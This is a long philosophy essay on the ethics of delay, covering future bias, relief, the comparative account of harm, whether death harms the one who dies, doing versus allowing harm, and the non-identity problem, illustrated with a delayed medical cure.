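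One could also reply that preferences can change without anyone being irrational. A young liberal, for example, may know that she will be conservative in middle age. But Dougherty points out that a political convert gives up her earlier view, whereas the future-biased patient thinks on both days that each preference is right for its own day. His argument assumes that she is one agent over time and ought to act like one. If we thought of Monday's patient and Wednesday's patient as different agents, their disagreement would be no more irrational than a disagreement between two people.

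The case also doesn't show which attitude to give up. Dougherty hesitantly blames future bias. *Can we turn people into pain pumps?* argues that the two attitudes can be irrational together without either being irrational alone, and finds no reason to think that if one were irrational, it would be future bias. Caruso, Latham and Miller, in *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?*, cite a 2023 study in which about 25% of people had both attitudes and actually made choices that left them worse off.

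In *Against Time Bias*, Greene and Sullivan (2015) argue that anyone who rejects near bias should also reject future bias. One of their arguments relies on regret. Suppose a future-biased woman can have a free dinner on Monday or an equally good one on Saturday. If she picks Monday, by Wednesday she will wish she had picked Saturday, but if she picks Saturday, she will never regret it. Since it seems reasonable to avoid choices we know we will regret, her future bias gives her a reason to choose Saturday's dinner, perhaps even if it is slightly worse. But if it is worse, she will regret choosing it while both dinners are still ahead of her. Avoiding regret therefore favours the worse dinner only if this regret matters less than the one she would feel on Wednesday after choosing Monday.

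Dougherty later gave an argument that doesn't involve risk or regret. Suppose a mother would accept an hour of pain on Tuesday only if it earned at least £500 for her child. If she gives past pain less than a tenth of the weight of future pain, then on Wednesday she will be glad to learn that she accepted it for £50. In *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, Dougherty claims that we should trade pain for other goods at the same rate whether the pain is past or future. Anyone who thinks a pain matters less once it is over will reject this claim, so the argument is unlikely to persuade a committed defender of future bias.

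### Does the passing of time justify relief?

The New Zealand philosopher Arthur Prior thought we can learn something about time from relief. When we say "Thank goodness that's over", we don't seem to be relieved that the pain has a certain date, because we knew the date all along. On one view of time, the present really moves, and future events become present and then past. If so, a past pain is objectively over, and relief would be a response to that fact.

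Philosophers who reject this view think that an event is past only relative to some other time, much as a town is north only relative to some other place. They can explain relief differently. We can often do something about future pain but nothing about past pain, so it is useful to care more about the future. Greene and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which people were less future-biased when they believed they could affect the past, which supports this explanation.

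Even if time does pass, we need a further premise to justify future bias. The passage of time would explain why yesterday's operation is over, but it wouldn't show that ten hours of agony matter less once they are over. Defenders of future bias may find it obvious that past pain matters less, but people who are neutral about time think this claim needs an argument.

People who would rather have their own pain behind them may not feel the same about someone else's. Parfit imagines an exile who hears that his dying mother faces months of terrible pain. A day later he learns that she has already suffered those months and is now dead. Parfit doesn't think this would comfort him. Brink, who defends temporal neutrality, thinks such cases make future bias suspect, because if being past made a pain less important, it should do so no matter who felt it.

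Hare agrees that the bias disappears when we care about someone far away, but he thinks it returns when the person is nearby. He thinks the bias could still be rational despite this difference, which may arise because we share the point of view of someone in the next room more easily than that of someone abroad. Similarly, Parfit noted that if the mother in his example were still alive, she would probably be indifferent to her past ordeal, and that might make her son feel better. The original example is also flawed because if the mother's months of pain are over, she has died sooner, so even a neutral son has a reason to hope that the pain is still to come.

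Other defences are more limited. Dale Dorsey offers what he calls a qualified defence of future bias, and Antti Kauppinen thinks it is permissible only in someone who never acts on it. Kauppinen's view permits the hospital patient to feel relieved but does not permit Dougherty's patient to take her pills. Phillips doubts that future bias, at least as philosophers usually understand it, can be either rational or irrational.

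### What people prefer in experiments

In *A Wrinkle in Time*, Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson (2008) asked people to imagine doing five hours of data entry and to say what they should be paid. Fernandes (2018) reports in *Is the future more valuable than the past?* that people who imagined doing the work in a month's time asked for $125.04 on average, and those who imagined having done it a month ago asked for $62.20. The two groups gave similar answers about how hard the work was, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Explains why the Future is More Important than the Past*. In another scenario, people awarded an accident victim 42% more when her suffering was still to come than when it was over.

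The difference disappeared when the same people judged both a past and a future event, which suggests that they didn't think the timing should matter. It also disappeared when a stranger was doing the data entry. Fernandes takes this as evidence that the nature of time doesn't explain the effect, since a stranger's work next month is just as much in the future as our own. She thinks we feel more strongly about future events because we can usually influence them, and that the habit persists when we can't.

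These results are only indirect evidence about future bias. Judgments about fair wages don't directly show when people would prefer to work, and a worker who can still refuse a job may reasonably ask for more than a worker who has finished it. The pattern also seems less reliable than it first appeared. In *Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Subjective Value of Past and Future Events*, Kvam, Baldwin and Westgate describe how it systematically reversed when they varied the size and timing of payoffs.

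In *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias Toward the Future*, Greene and colleagues had 813 people read about an astronaut halfway through a ten-year voyage. The ship's machine serves bland food except on one day, when it serves the astronaut's favourite meal or, in another version, the one the astronaut most dislikes. The astronaut wakes up unsure whether this happened yesterday or will happen tomorrow. Participants rated which they would prefer on a seven-point scale, where 4 was neutral and higher scores meant more future bias. They averaged 5.76 when they imagined being the astronaut and 4.87 when the astronaut was a man called Freddie. A second study with 353 new participants also found future bias about Freddie's meals.

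The team then changed the amounts, so that the choice was between ten meals in the past and one tomorrow. This table shows the answers of the 302 people they included:

| Meals | Future-biased answer | Opposite answer | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own favourite | 12.9% | 65.7% | 21.4% |
| Own most disliked | 62.5% | 18.2% | 19.3% |
| Freddie's favourite | 16.2% | 64.9% | 18.9% |
| Freddie's most disliked | 77.1% | 12.9% | 10.0% |

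Most people preferred ten horrible meals in the past to one tomorrow, as Parfit would have predicted. But most also preferred ten delicious meals in the past to one tomorrow, so they evidently gave past pleasures some weight. If the passing of time justified future bias, we would expect it to make past pleasures and pains matter less by about the same amount. Greene and colleagues suggest that this difference could support a new argument against future bias.

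But memory may account for part of the difference. The astronaut's confusion lasts only a moment, so someone who has eaten ten favourite meals can go on enjoying the memory of them, while Parfit's patient has no such memories. People may also think differently about a bad meal than about ten hours of surgery. The researchers excluded 220 of their 522 recruits for not answering the questions or failing an attention check.

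The answers about Freddie are a problem for both Brink and Hare. Freddie could hardly be further away, yet most people wanted his bad meals to be over, even if that meant ten bad meals in the past instead of one in the future. Wheeler, in a University of Chicago dissertation, also found that people prefer other people's pain to be in the past. Greene and colleagues suggest that participants imagined themselves in Freddie's place, which is harder to do with an anonymous stranger. A defender of neutrality could still argue that we judge best when we don't imagine ourselves in someone else's place, but can no longer claim that future bias is limited to our own pains and pleasures.

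### The order of goods in a life

Brink allows that a person who is neutral about dates may still care about the order of events in a life. Suppose the four main decades of one life contain 2, 4, 6 and 8 units of well-being, while those of another contain 8, 6, 4 and 2. Both total 20. Hardisty and Weber (2009) report in *Discounting future green* that people tend to prefer improving sequences to declining ones with the same average.

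The American philosopher David Velleman argued that an improving life can be better than a declining one with the same total happiness. One of his examples compares two people who are unhappily married for ten years and happily married afterwards. The first stays with the same spouse, and what the couple learn from their troubles makes the later years happy. The second divorces and immediately finds a happier marriage with someone else. Even if both lives contain the same amounts of happiness in the same order, the first may seem better because the bad years contributed to the good ones.

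If Velleman is right, order matters mainly because it affects how events are connected. A poor man who wins the lottery at 60 has an improving life, but his earlier hardships did nothing to bring about his success. Some of the appeal of improvement may also come from hope and pleasant anticipation, which already count towards a life's total well-being. The philosopher Meghan Sullivan is more sceptical. According to a summary on the blog (Roughly) Daily, she thinks it is a mistake to save the best part of a holiday for last merely for the sake of the holiday's shape.

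A preference for improvement is very different from near bias. Someone at the start of life who halved the weight of each successive decade would value the declining life at 12.25 units and the improving one at only 6.5. A preference for improvement also doesn't depend on calendar dates, because a life that begins fifty years later can have the same pattern. But moving a year of illness from age 20 to age 70 might make a life worse even if the illness were no more painful, because a life that began with a recovery would now end with a decline.

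## When does a delay harm someone, and is causing it as bad as doing harm?

Someone who thinks timing doesn't matter in itself can still object to a delay because it leaves people worse off. Suppose a hospital treats two cancer patients a month late. Ana's tumour grows so slowly that she recovers as well as she would have with prompt treatment. Ben's tumour spreads during the month, and he dies ten years earlier than he would have if treated on time. The delay harms Ben but not Ana, even though they wait equally long.

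We should expect this on the comparative account of harm, which says that an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Hanna's (2015) version, in *Harm*, says that an event harms a person overall if she is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't happen. That world lacks the event but otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one.

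The comparison covers a person's whole life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) gives the example of having a cavity filled. Someone who puts off the appointment benefits that afternoon by avoiding the drill, but the delay is bad for her overall if her tooth then aches for months.

It isn't always obvious what would have happened without a delay. If a company postpones a treatment by six months, it might otherwise have released the treatment promptly, or it might have cancelled the project, in which case the postponement helped patients. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, analyses harming someone as causing them to be worse off than they would be under some chosen alternative. A patient who gets the treatment in July is worse off than if she had got it in January and better off than if she had never got it. Both comparisons are correct, and people who disagree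 about whether the company harmed her may have different comparisons in mind.

### Postponing, preventing and hastening death

Nobody has ever prevented a death, only delayed it. A vaccine may save a child from measles, but she will still die of something else, perhaps at 85. The delay helps her because death takes away the life that would have followed it, and dying later lets her live part of that life. By contrast, delaying a painful hour from January to July does nothing for a patient, because the hour is just as long in July.

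When we say a doctor prevented a death, we usually mean that she stopped one cause of death and no other was about to take its place. Hanser similarly says in *Killing and Letting Die* that preventing one particular death generally benefits the victim only if he doesn't die in some other way almost immediately. If someone pulls a man out of the path of a bus and a second bus kills him a minute later, the rescue gave him one more minute of life. There is no sharp line between postponing a death and preventing it, and what matters is how much more life the person gets and how good that life is.

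This affects how we measure the harm a delay does. Suppose 6,000 people die while a treatment is held up for six months. With prompt treatment, half of them would have lived another 40 years, and the others would have died of something else within a month. The first group loses 120,000 years of life because of the delay, and the second group loses at most 250.

By the same reasoning, hastening an inevitable death by an hour is usually a small harm, though it could be a large one if the dying woman's son was about to arrive. But most people think killing someone who has an hour to live is terrible. English judges have been strict about this too. According to the Society of Apothecaries' *2023 Apothecaries Lecture* (2023), the judge in a 1957 case told the jury that a doctor may relieve pain even if the treatment incidentally shortens life. In 1992, another judge said that using drugs with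 the primary purpose of hastening death can never be lawful. This rule depends on the doctor's purpose and makes no exception for patients who have little time left.

McMahan (1995), in *Killing and Equality*, imagines two soldiers who each murder a villager. One kills Young, who is 20, and the other kills Old, who is 90 and has only weeks or months to live. Young loses far more, yet the two killings seem equally wrong. To test whether we are judging the soldiers, who seem equally wicked, rather than the killings, McMahan supposes that Young's killer enjoys it while Old's killer is reluctant and acts only to avoid being mocked. He still finds the killings equally wrong.

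He tentatively suggests that this is because killing a person violates the respect we owe her, and that respect doesn't depend on how long she has left to live. For animals with much simpler minds, he thinks the wrongness of killing does depend on how much they lose by dying. But he accepts that someone who could stop only one of the murders should save Young, because Young's death would have worse consequences.

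Hastening a death by an hour can therefore be a small harm and a grave wrong. So it matters whether holding back a treatment is like killing the patients or like failing to rescue them. If it is like failing to rescue them, shortening a life by an hour is only about as serious as the loss of that hour, but if it is like killing, it could be very serious. Even for killing, it may sometimes matter that the victim had little time left. McMahan (2018) suggests that killing an innocent bystander might be justified as the lesser evil if she would unavoidably die soon anyway.

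### When someone else would have caused the same delay

The comparative account has trouble with pre-emption, where one cause produces a harm that a second cause was about to produce. Suppose two officials must both approve a treatment. The first refuses, which delays it by six months, and 6,000 people die as a result. Her colleague never had to act, but would have refused the next morning if she had approved it. The comparative account therefore implies that her refusal harmed none of the people who died because of it, since it left them no worse off than they would otherwise have been.

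It can be implausible to say that an act harms someone only if they would have been better off without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes an example by the philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder. Franz, an SS officer, tortures a man to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing in the same way at the same time. Franz obviously harmed the man, even though the man would have been no better off without him.

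If the second cause would have acted slightly later, a defender of the account can say that the first cause deprived the victim of the time in between. But this makes the harm far too small. Someone who shoots a healthy man one second before another gunman would have done so has surely deprived him of more than a second of life. The reply also doesn't apply to Franz's case, where there is no time in between.

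A more promising reply appeals to plural harm, the idea that several events can together harm someone even if none of them does so alone. The philosopher Neil Feit developed it from a suggestion by Parfit. The patients would have been better off if the first official hadn't refused and her colleague hadn't been ready to, so perhaps the refusal and the readiness harmed them together. *Plural harm* argues that Feit's version is fatally flawed and gives general reasons to doubt that this approach can work. Even if it can, it leaves open how to judge the first official, the only one who acted.

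According to *Harm* (de Villiers-Botha, 2018), Ben Bradley considers the comparative account the most plausible one available but thinks that two problems defeat it, one of which is pre-emption. Hanna defends the account. Adam Wingårdh (*The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, LSE, 2026) thinks objections based on special cases have limited force, but he offers a more general objection.

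Hanser's work suggests a way to criticise Franz without settling this dispute. He thinks a killing is objectionable because the killer's act causes that particular death, even if someone else would have killed the victim moments later. He also thinks failing to prevent a death is generally objectionable only if preventing it would have benefited the victim. So the first official's excuse, that her colleague would have refused anyway, is good if she merely failed to help the patients, but poor if what she did was more like killing them.

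### When is death bad for the person who dies?

We have assumed that Ben's early death harmed him. The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus denied that death is ever bad for the person who dies, because he thought that everything good or bad for us lies in what we experience, and the dead experience nothing. If he was right, a fatal delay in treatment can harm patients through the pain of dying and relatives through grief, but it doesn't harm patients who die in their sleep.

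The philosopher Thomas Nagel replied in 1970 that something can be bad for us because of the good things it prevents. A sedative that makes a woman sleep through her daughter's wedding is bad for her even if she has pleasant dreams. Death can likewise be bad because it deprives someone of good years, though it can also be good for someone whose remaining years would have been miserable.

But the sleeping woman still exists during the wedding, so we can say when she is missing out. It is harder to say this about someone who has died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on death gives the example of Hilda, who dies painlessly in 2008 at the age of 25. She would otherwise have lived another 30 years, most of them good. Philosophers have given several answers to the question of when her death makes her worse off:

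- Before she dies. George Pitcher thought that death can harm people earlier by thwarting desires they have while alive. If Hilda spent 2007 training to be a doctor, perhaps her coming death already made that year worse for her. Bradley objects that if you wanted it not to snow today and it does, things are going badly for you today. They weren't going badly yesterday, when you had the desire. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Badness of Death* (2014) quotes this objection.
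- When she dies. Julian Lamont says the harm happens when some event ensures that she won't get the good things she could have had. But someone who catches flu on Monday and first feels ill on Wednesday doesn't seem worse off on Monday.
- After she dies. Feit and Bradley say she is worse off during the years she would have enjoyed. The difficulty is that Hilda no longer exists. Even if we can still make true statements about her, it seems odd to say that she has a level of well-being in 2020, even a level of zero. A bag of concrete doesn't have one either.
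- Always. Fred Feldman points out that if her death is bad for her, this is an eternal truth, like the fact that 6 is less than 7. But that tells us when the statement is true, and we wanted to know when Hilda is worse off.
- At no time. Jens Johansson calls this view atemporalism. Hilda's life as a whole is worse than it would have been, but there is no time at which she is worse off. A common worry is that this makes death a special kind of evil, since most misfortunes are bad for us at particular times.

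Nagel suggested that the harm of death has no definite time. William Grey compares this to the onset of baldness, which has blurred boundaries, but even a blurred period has to come before, during or after the death. *Dissolving Death's Time-of-Harm Problem* (Timmerman 2022) describes the question of when death harms someone as one of the biggest challenges for anyone who thinks death can be bad for the person who dies.

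Atemporalism seems the least problematic of these answers, and a harm without a date can still be a reason not to delay. An official choosing between January and July needs to know how patients' lives will go under each option. If Hilda would live to 55 under one and die at 25 under the other, that is enough to prefer the first, whether or not the harm to her has a date. Even someone who discounts later well-being can work out how much she loses, because the missing years would have had dates. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 30 equally good years count for about as much as 20 undiscounted years.

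An Epicurean could insist that nothing is bad for us unless it makes us worse off at some time. But even Epicurus seems to have accepted that something is good for us if it gives us pleasant experiences. So if a treatment would give a patient 30 happy years, he would have to agree that releasing it early benefits her, even if her death would not have harmed her. That gives him a reason to release it early, although he would call a delay a failure to benefit patients rather than a harm to them.

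### Is a failure to help a harm?

Under the comparative account, it is very easy to harm people. Suppose a friend decides to give you a winning lottery ticket but dies of a stroke before handing it over. You are far worse off than if he had lived, yet it seems strange to say that his death harmed you. Most of us would also be better off if we were geniuses, but we don't usually think that our lack of genius harms us. The other problem Bradley sees in the account is related and concerns omissions. If failing to help someone leaves her worse off than helping would have, the account seems to count the failure as harming her.

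Nagel suggested that missing out on something is a misfortune only if it was a realistic possibility. This helps explain why we don't say that the scientists of 1850 harmed their patients by failing to discover penicillin. But when a finished treatment is sitting in a warehouse, patients could easily have had it, so the delay is a real misfortune for them. We still have to ask whether the owner of the warehouse harmed them or merely allowed them to come to harm.

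Many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. The British philosopher Philippa Foot explained the difference in terms of sequences of events. On her account, a person does harm by starting a harmful sequence or by keeping one going that would have stopped, and allows harm by letting an existing sequence continue or by removing an obstacle that would have stopped it. A poisoner does harm by starting a sequence that ends in death, while a company that postpones its treatment for a disease allows harm by letting the disease continue.

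Foot connected this with rights. We have negative rights against interference and positive rights to help, and it usually takes more to justify violating a negative right. The American philosopher Warren Quinn argued that our bodies would not belong to us without this difference. If other people were allowed to destroy your body whenever they gained more than you lost, your wishes about it would count for nothing. Your body would belong to the community, which could use it wherever it did the most good.

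Howard-Snyder replied that Quinn hadn't shown what is special about negative rights, since giving priority to rights over the upper half of the body would also give people some control over their bodies. Fiona Woollard tries to explain what is special about them. She argues that people's bodies belong to them only if they are protected both from others' harmful interference and from constant demands to use their bodies for others' benefit. We therefore need both constraints on doing harm and permission to allow some harm. In 3:16am's *On Doing and Allowing Harm*, she gives the example of running a marathon to raise money for a life-saving charity. She has a moral reason to run, but nobody can demand that she justify not running.

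Saving 6,000 lives is a much stronger reason to act than a marathon, so the maker may well have to justify keeping the treatment in a warehouse. Woollard's argument supports the maker having some freedom over its own property, but doesn't show that this freedom is unlimited.

Someone can also do harm by delaying, even if the delay involves no action. Foot pointed out that an actor who fails to turn up usually spoils the performance, rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. We might say something similar about a supplier who promises a hospital insulin by Friday and doesn't deliver it, because the hospital would have bought it elsewhere if it hadn't relied on the promise.

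### Withholding, withdrawing and blocking help

A company withholds help if it has never released its treatment, and withdraws help if it stops supplying it. A state that forbids everyone to sell the treatment blocks help that others would have given. McMahan compares two cases that show why these differences matter. In one, a man learns that, because of a misunderstanding, his accountant is about to give away a tenth of his income to save people in a poor village. He phones and stops the payment. In the other, a firefighter puts a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, and the victim's enemy pulls it away. Both men act to prevent a rescue, but the first seems merely to let people die while the second kills.

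McMahan's explanation is that withdrawing help counts as allowing harm only if the person who withdraws it also provided it, and the help either isn't working yet or needs something more from him to keep working. The man with the accountant meets both conditions, but the enemy fails the first because he didn't provide the net. On this view, a company that stops making a monthly injection lets its patients die, because they need a new dose from it each month. If it remotely switched off heart implants that would have kept working without its help, it would kill its patients.

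On McMahan's view, a state that bans other people's treatments does harm, because it blocks help that it didn't provide. Quinn would probably agree, since his test is whether the agent's most direct contribution to the harm is an action. While an application is pending for a new drug, for example, the maker can't sell it because the state has made that illegal, even though officials may describe the application as something they haven't got round to.

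Other philosophers disagree. Foot thought that removing an obstacle to harm is a way of allowing it, and Samuel Rickless applies this to every case of removing a safety net. He thinks we judge the enemy harshly because the enemy is malicious. If a passer-by moved the net to catch five other people, Rickless would say that she let the first person die. This view seems too lenient on a state that blocks a treatment and saves nobody by doing so, but it works quite well for a ban that protects people from a dangerous product.

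Hanser treats preventing people from being saved as a separate category. He thinks it is morally equivalent to letting them die if the person who interferes owns the resources they need, but not otherwise. This matters for a ban because the company usually owns the treatment. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place such cases between doing harm and allowing it, and think we should sacrifice more to avoid blocking a rescue than to carry one out.

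Ownership can also change how we judge a delay. A company that postpones its own treatment but leaves competitors free to sell theirs only withholds help. If it uses a patent to stop them, it also blocks others from helping, which is closer to what the state does. A patient who has already paid for her medicine has a stronger complaint against customs officers who seize it than against a law that stopped anyone from developing it.

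### Imposing a risk

Releasing a dangerous product can start a new harmful sequence, so any resulting deaths are harm the company does. This is true even if the deaths were unlikely. A poisoner whose dose had a 20% chance of failing has still killed his victim if it works. The probability affects how bad it was to take the risk, but it doesn't turn killing into letting die.

Releasing a product may not be justified even if it saves more people than it kills. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagines someone driving five people to hospital for anti-venom they need before a plague of poisonous snakes reaches their town. He will be too late unless he runs over a person blocking the road. Most people think he must not run the person over, even though the five will die if he stops.

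The person in the road hasn't agreed to be killed and gains nothing from it, whereas someone who takes a risky medicine accepts the risk for her own benefit. Quinn holds that rights against harm protect our say over our own bodies, so it matters a great deal whether we agree. A company therefore needs a much stronger justification for a product that might poison its customers' neighbours than for one that endangers only informed customers. Advanced AI may put everyone at risk, which makes consent much harder to obtain.

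Strict rules against causing harm can seem to forbid almost everything. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill point out that our ordinary actions may cause terrible, unforeseeable harm in the distant future. A patient who recovers because of a new drug might have a descendant who starts a war. If doing harm is so much harder to justify than allowing it, perhaps we should do as little as possible. In reply, Charlotte Unruh judges an act by whether it raises anyone's risk of harm, given what we can know beforehand. Selling a drug with a known chance of killing people does raise their risk, but curing a patient doesn't make a war any more likely as far as we can tell, because her descendant might just as well prevent one.

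Delay can be especially bad once a company has released something dangerous. Suppose a woman put poison in a teapot this morning and can still warn the man who will drink from it this afternoon. If she says nothing, she allows what she did earlier to become a killing, though her silence itself doesn't kill him. Hanna thinks she has to warn him even if she could instead save five strangers from drowning, which is what she normally ought to do. Similarly, a company that learns its product is poisoning people can't excuse a late recall by saying that it spent the time helping a larger number of others.

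### Does the difference between doing and allowing matter?

The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks the distinction between doing and allowing harm carries no moral weight in itself. He challenges its defenders to find an account of the distinction that fits our judgments and explains why it should matter. One proposal is that we merely allow a harm if it would have happened even if we had never existed. Kagan imagines a king who lets his younger brother starve. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and survived, so the proposal implies that the king killed him, when the king clearly let him die. We could ask instead what would have happened if the king had behaved differently, but then every failure to save someone would count as doing harm.

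James Rachels attacked the distinction between killing and letting die with a pair of examples. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him drown. Rachels thought Jones was just as bad as Smith, and *Killing and Starving to Death* defends the general view that letting people die is as bad as killing them. Kagan rejects this way of arguing, because a factor can make no difference in one pair of cases and still matter in another, just as multiplying by a number makes no difference if the other number is zero.

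Quinn also replies to Rachels. He thinks killing takes more to justify than letting die, but that the two can be equally bad when neither is justified. Jones has no justification, and a company would have none if it held back a cure because its director wanted a particular patient to die.

McMahan, who did much to clarify the distinction, also has doubts about it. He writes in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993) that the intuitions behind it may be less well grounded than we would like. In a passage reproduced in *doing and allowing*, he considers a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. If we let the two die, one more person dies than if we kill. He finds it hard to believe that how we act on one occasion could matter more than everything good in that additional person's life.

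Some of our intuitions may also depend on wording. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a plan with a certain outcome and a gamble, for a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the certain plan was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when the same plan was described as one under which 400 would die. We can likewise say that releasing the treatment in July saves everyone who falls ill from then on, or that it kills the 6,000 people who could have had it earlier.

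Kamm replies that we can usually find the right starting point by asking what would happen if the agent didn't intervene. If the company does nothing, the patients die, so a late release still helps them, but less than an early one would. If the state does nothing, the company sells the treatment and the patients live, so a ban makes them worse off. She also asks us to imagine a runaway trolley heading for five people, with five others on a side track. It would plainly be wrong to divert the trolley and kill the second five, but if doing harm and allowing it were equally bad, it wouldn't matter whether we did. This is good evidence that the distinction matters to us, although someone who shares Kagan's view can say our intuition is mistaken.

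This disagreement can change what a company or state should do. As a simplified example, suppose that releasing the treatment in January would save 6,000 patients, but pollution from the factory would kill other people who would not benefit from the treatment. If doing harm and allowing it are equally bad, the company should release the treatment if the pollution would kill fewer than 6,000 people, and the state should ban it if the pollution would kill more.

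Now suppose that doing harm takes ten times as much to justify as allowing it, and that a ban counts as doing harm. The company may then release the treatment only if it would kill fewer than 600 people, and the state may ban it only if it would kill more than 60,000. If it would kill 5,000, the company ought to hold it back, but the state ought not to force the company to do so. If a ban only allows the patients to die, as Rickless's view suggests, the state's limit falls back to 6,000.

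Defenders of the distinction don't have to accept a fixed ratio like this. A state may also have a special duty to protect people from being poisoned by companies, which would lower the number of deaths needed to justify a ban. The company's limit would also change if the people at risk were the patients themselves. Suppose each patient is certain to die without the treatment and has a one in four chance of dying from it. If they know this and want the treatment, the company has little reason to make them wait, even on Quinn's view.

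## Who is harmed if the delay changes which people are born?

An act can harm someone who won't be born for another century. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, imagines leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. If he had buried the glass safely, the same child would have walked through the wood unhurt. She is therefore worse off than she would otherwise have been, which is all the comparative account of harm requires. Parfit compares this to shooting an arrow into a distant wood and hitting someone. The archer can't excuse himself by saying his victim was far away or that he didn't know who it would be.

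The glass doesn't affect who is born, but many decisions with distant effects do. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit contrasts two nuclear disasters. In the first, a lazy technician doesn't check a tank of waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands of people. They would have been born even if he had checked it, so he harmed them, as the glass harmed the child. In the second, a community chooses a risky energy policy for a higher standard of living, and a similar disaster follows two centuries later. But under a safer policy, people would have lived differently for two hundred years, and none of the victims would have existed. If their lives were worth living, the policy didn't make them worse off. This puzzle, which arises when a choice affects which people will exist, is called the non-identity problem.

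### Why timing affects who is born

Each of us grew from one egg and one of millions of sperm. If your parents had conceived a few seconds earlier or later, the child would almost certainly have grown from a different sperm. Since philosophers disagree about whether that child could still have been you, Parfit makes the more cautious claim that you would never have existed if your parents hadn't conceived you within a month of when they did. Even someone who thinks you could have grown from different cells can accept this, because no other couple was about to have a child just like you.

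Small events can change when people conceive. During the British miners' strike of 1974, television closed down an hour early, which Parfit says affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. Larger changes also affect who marries whom, and the effects spread with each generation. Parfit asks how many of us would have been born if nobody had invented railways. He thinks that one or two centuries after a major policy choice, everyone in the community would owe their existence to it.

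The problem also arises within a single family. Suppose a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child and gives him a bad start in life because she is young. We might have told her that it would be better for her child if she waited a few years. But if she had waited, she would have had a different child, and this boy would never have existed. His life is worth living, so her decision wasn't worse for him.

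Parfit describes a real dispute of this kind. After a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a middle-aged man wrote angrily to *The Times*. His mother had been 14 when he was born. They had both struggled while he was young, but he now had a good life, and he was outraged that the politician seemed to think it would have been better if she hadn't had him. Parfit thinks the politician was implying this and was right, but he thinks the reason can't be anything the mother did to her son.

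A community faces the same problem if it uses up its natural resources. In Parfit's example, this makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. The people who live in the worse period would not have existed if the community had conserved its resources. If their lives are still worth living, using up the resources doesn't make anyone who ever lives worse off. Parfit still thinks there must be some moral reason against doing it.

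### A cure that comes thirty years late

Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year, all of them at the age of 20 and after good lives. In 2030 a government closes the only laboratory that is about to produce a cure. Rebuilding the programme takes thirty years, so the cure arrives in 2060 and 300,000 people die in the meantime. Those who die in the first twenty years were alive when the laboratory closed. Those who die in the last ten were born later, and we can suppose that 60,000 of them would never have been born if the laboratory had stayed open.

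| People who die before the cure arrives | Number | Did the closure make them worse off? |
|---|---|---|
| Alive in 2030 | 200,000 | Yes |
| Born later, but would have existed anyway | 40,000 | Yes |
| Exist only because of the closure | 60,000 | No |

A girl who was five in 2030 and dies in 2045 can say that the closure deprived her of most of her life. So can a boy born in 2032 to parents whose lives the closure hadn't yet affected, because he is in the same position as the child in the wood. But suppose a man's first wife dies of the disease in 2033. He remarries and has a daughter, who dies of it in 2055. The daughter's death is just as bad as the others, but if the laboratory had stayed open, the first wife would have lived and the daughter would never have been born.

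The closure did not make the daughter worse off. Parfit leaves open whether causing people to exist benefits them. If it does, the closure benefited her, and if it doesn't, the closure was neither better nor worse for her.

The division between the second and third groups is a guess, and the second may be much smaller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* says that even a split-second delay would very probably change which sperm fertilises an egg. If so, news of the closure might soon affect almost every conception in the country, and hardly anyone conceived after 2030 could say that it made them worse off.

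It also matters whether the government makes one decision or many. Suppose the cure was ready in 2030, and the government voted every January to hold it back another year. The daughter owes her existence to the early votes, but she was alive for the later ones. If the vote in January 2055 had gone the other way, she would have survived. All 300,000 people could therefore object to at least one of the votes, even though 60,000 of them couldn't object to the first. A long delay that officials can end at any time harms more people than one they can't reverse, even if the same number die.

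### Comparing lives instead of people

Parfit's answer is to compare how well people's lives go under each option, whether or not they are the same people. If the same number of people would ever live in either of two outcomes, he thinks the outcome whose people are worse off is worse. This explains why the girl should wait. It also implies that it would have been better if her son had never existed and another child had taken his place. Parfit accepts this, but he doesn't think it means that the son's existence is bad, or that a mother who loves him is irrational if she has no regrets.

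He tests the principle with two medical programmes. One would test pregnant women for a condition that gives their children a disability, and treat the women who have it. The other would test women before they conceive for a condition that causes the same disability but always disappears within two months, and advise those who have it to wait. Either programme would reduce the number of children born with the disability by 1,000 a year, but there is only enough money for one.

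If the government cancels the treatment programme, 1,000 children a year will have a disability that treatment would have prevented. If it cancels the programme that advises parents to wait before conceiving, 1,000 children a year will have a disability, but they would not have existed if the programme had gone ahead, because their parents would have waited and had other children. Parfit thinks the programmes are equally worthwhile, because the children in the first group would be no worse off than those in the second and, in his view, have no stronger claim to help. He would choose the advice programme if it prevented slightly more cases. He admits that some people disagree, and someone who thinks morality is about what we do to particular people will naturally prefer treatment.

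If Parfit is right, the 60,000 deaths in the third row of the table count as heavily against the closure as any of the others. But his principle applies only when the same number of people would live either way. Many of those who die at 20 would have had children, so the closure probably also changes the size of the population. We therefore need a principle that covers different numbers of people, and each of the obvious candidates has serious problems:

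- We could add up everyone's well-being. But then 10 billion people with 100 units each would be worse than the same people and many others, 2 trillion in all, with one unit each. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion, because lives with one unit would be barely worth living.
- We could take the average. But then it would be bad to have a very happy child if everyone else was even happier.
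- We could count a life as an improvement only if it is above some critical level, say 10 units. Creating 100 people with 5 units each would then make things worse by 500 units, while creating 10 people with miserable lives at minus 20 would make things worse by only 300. It would be better to create the miserable people.

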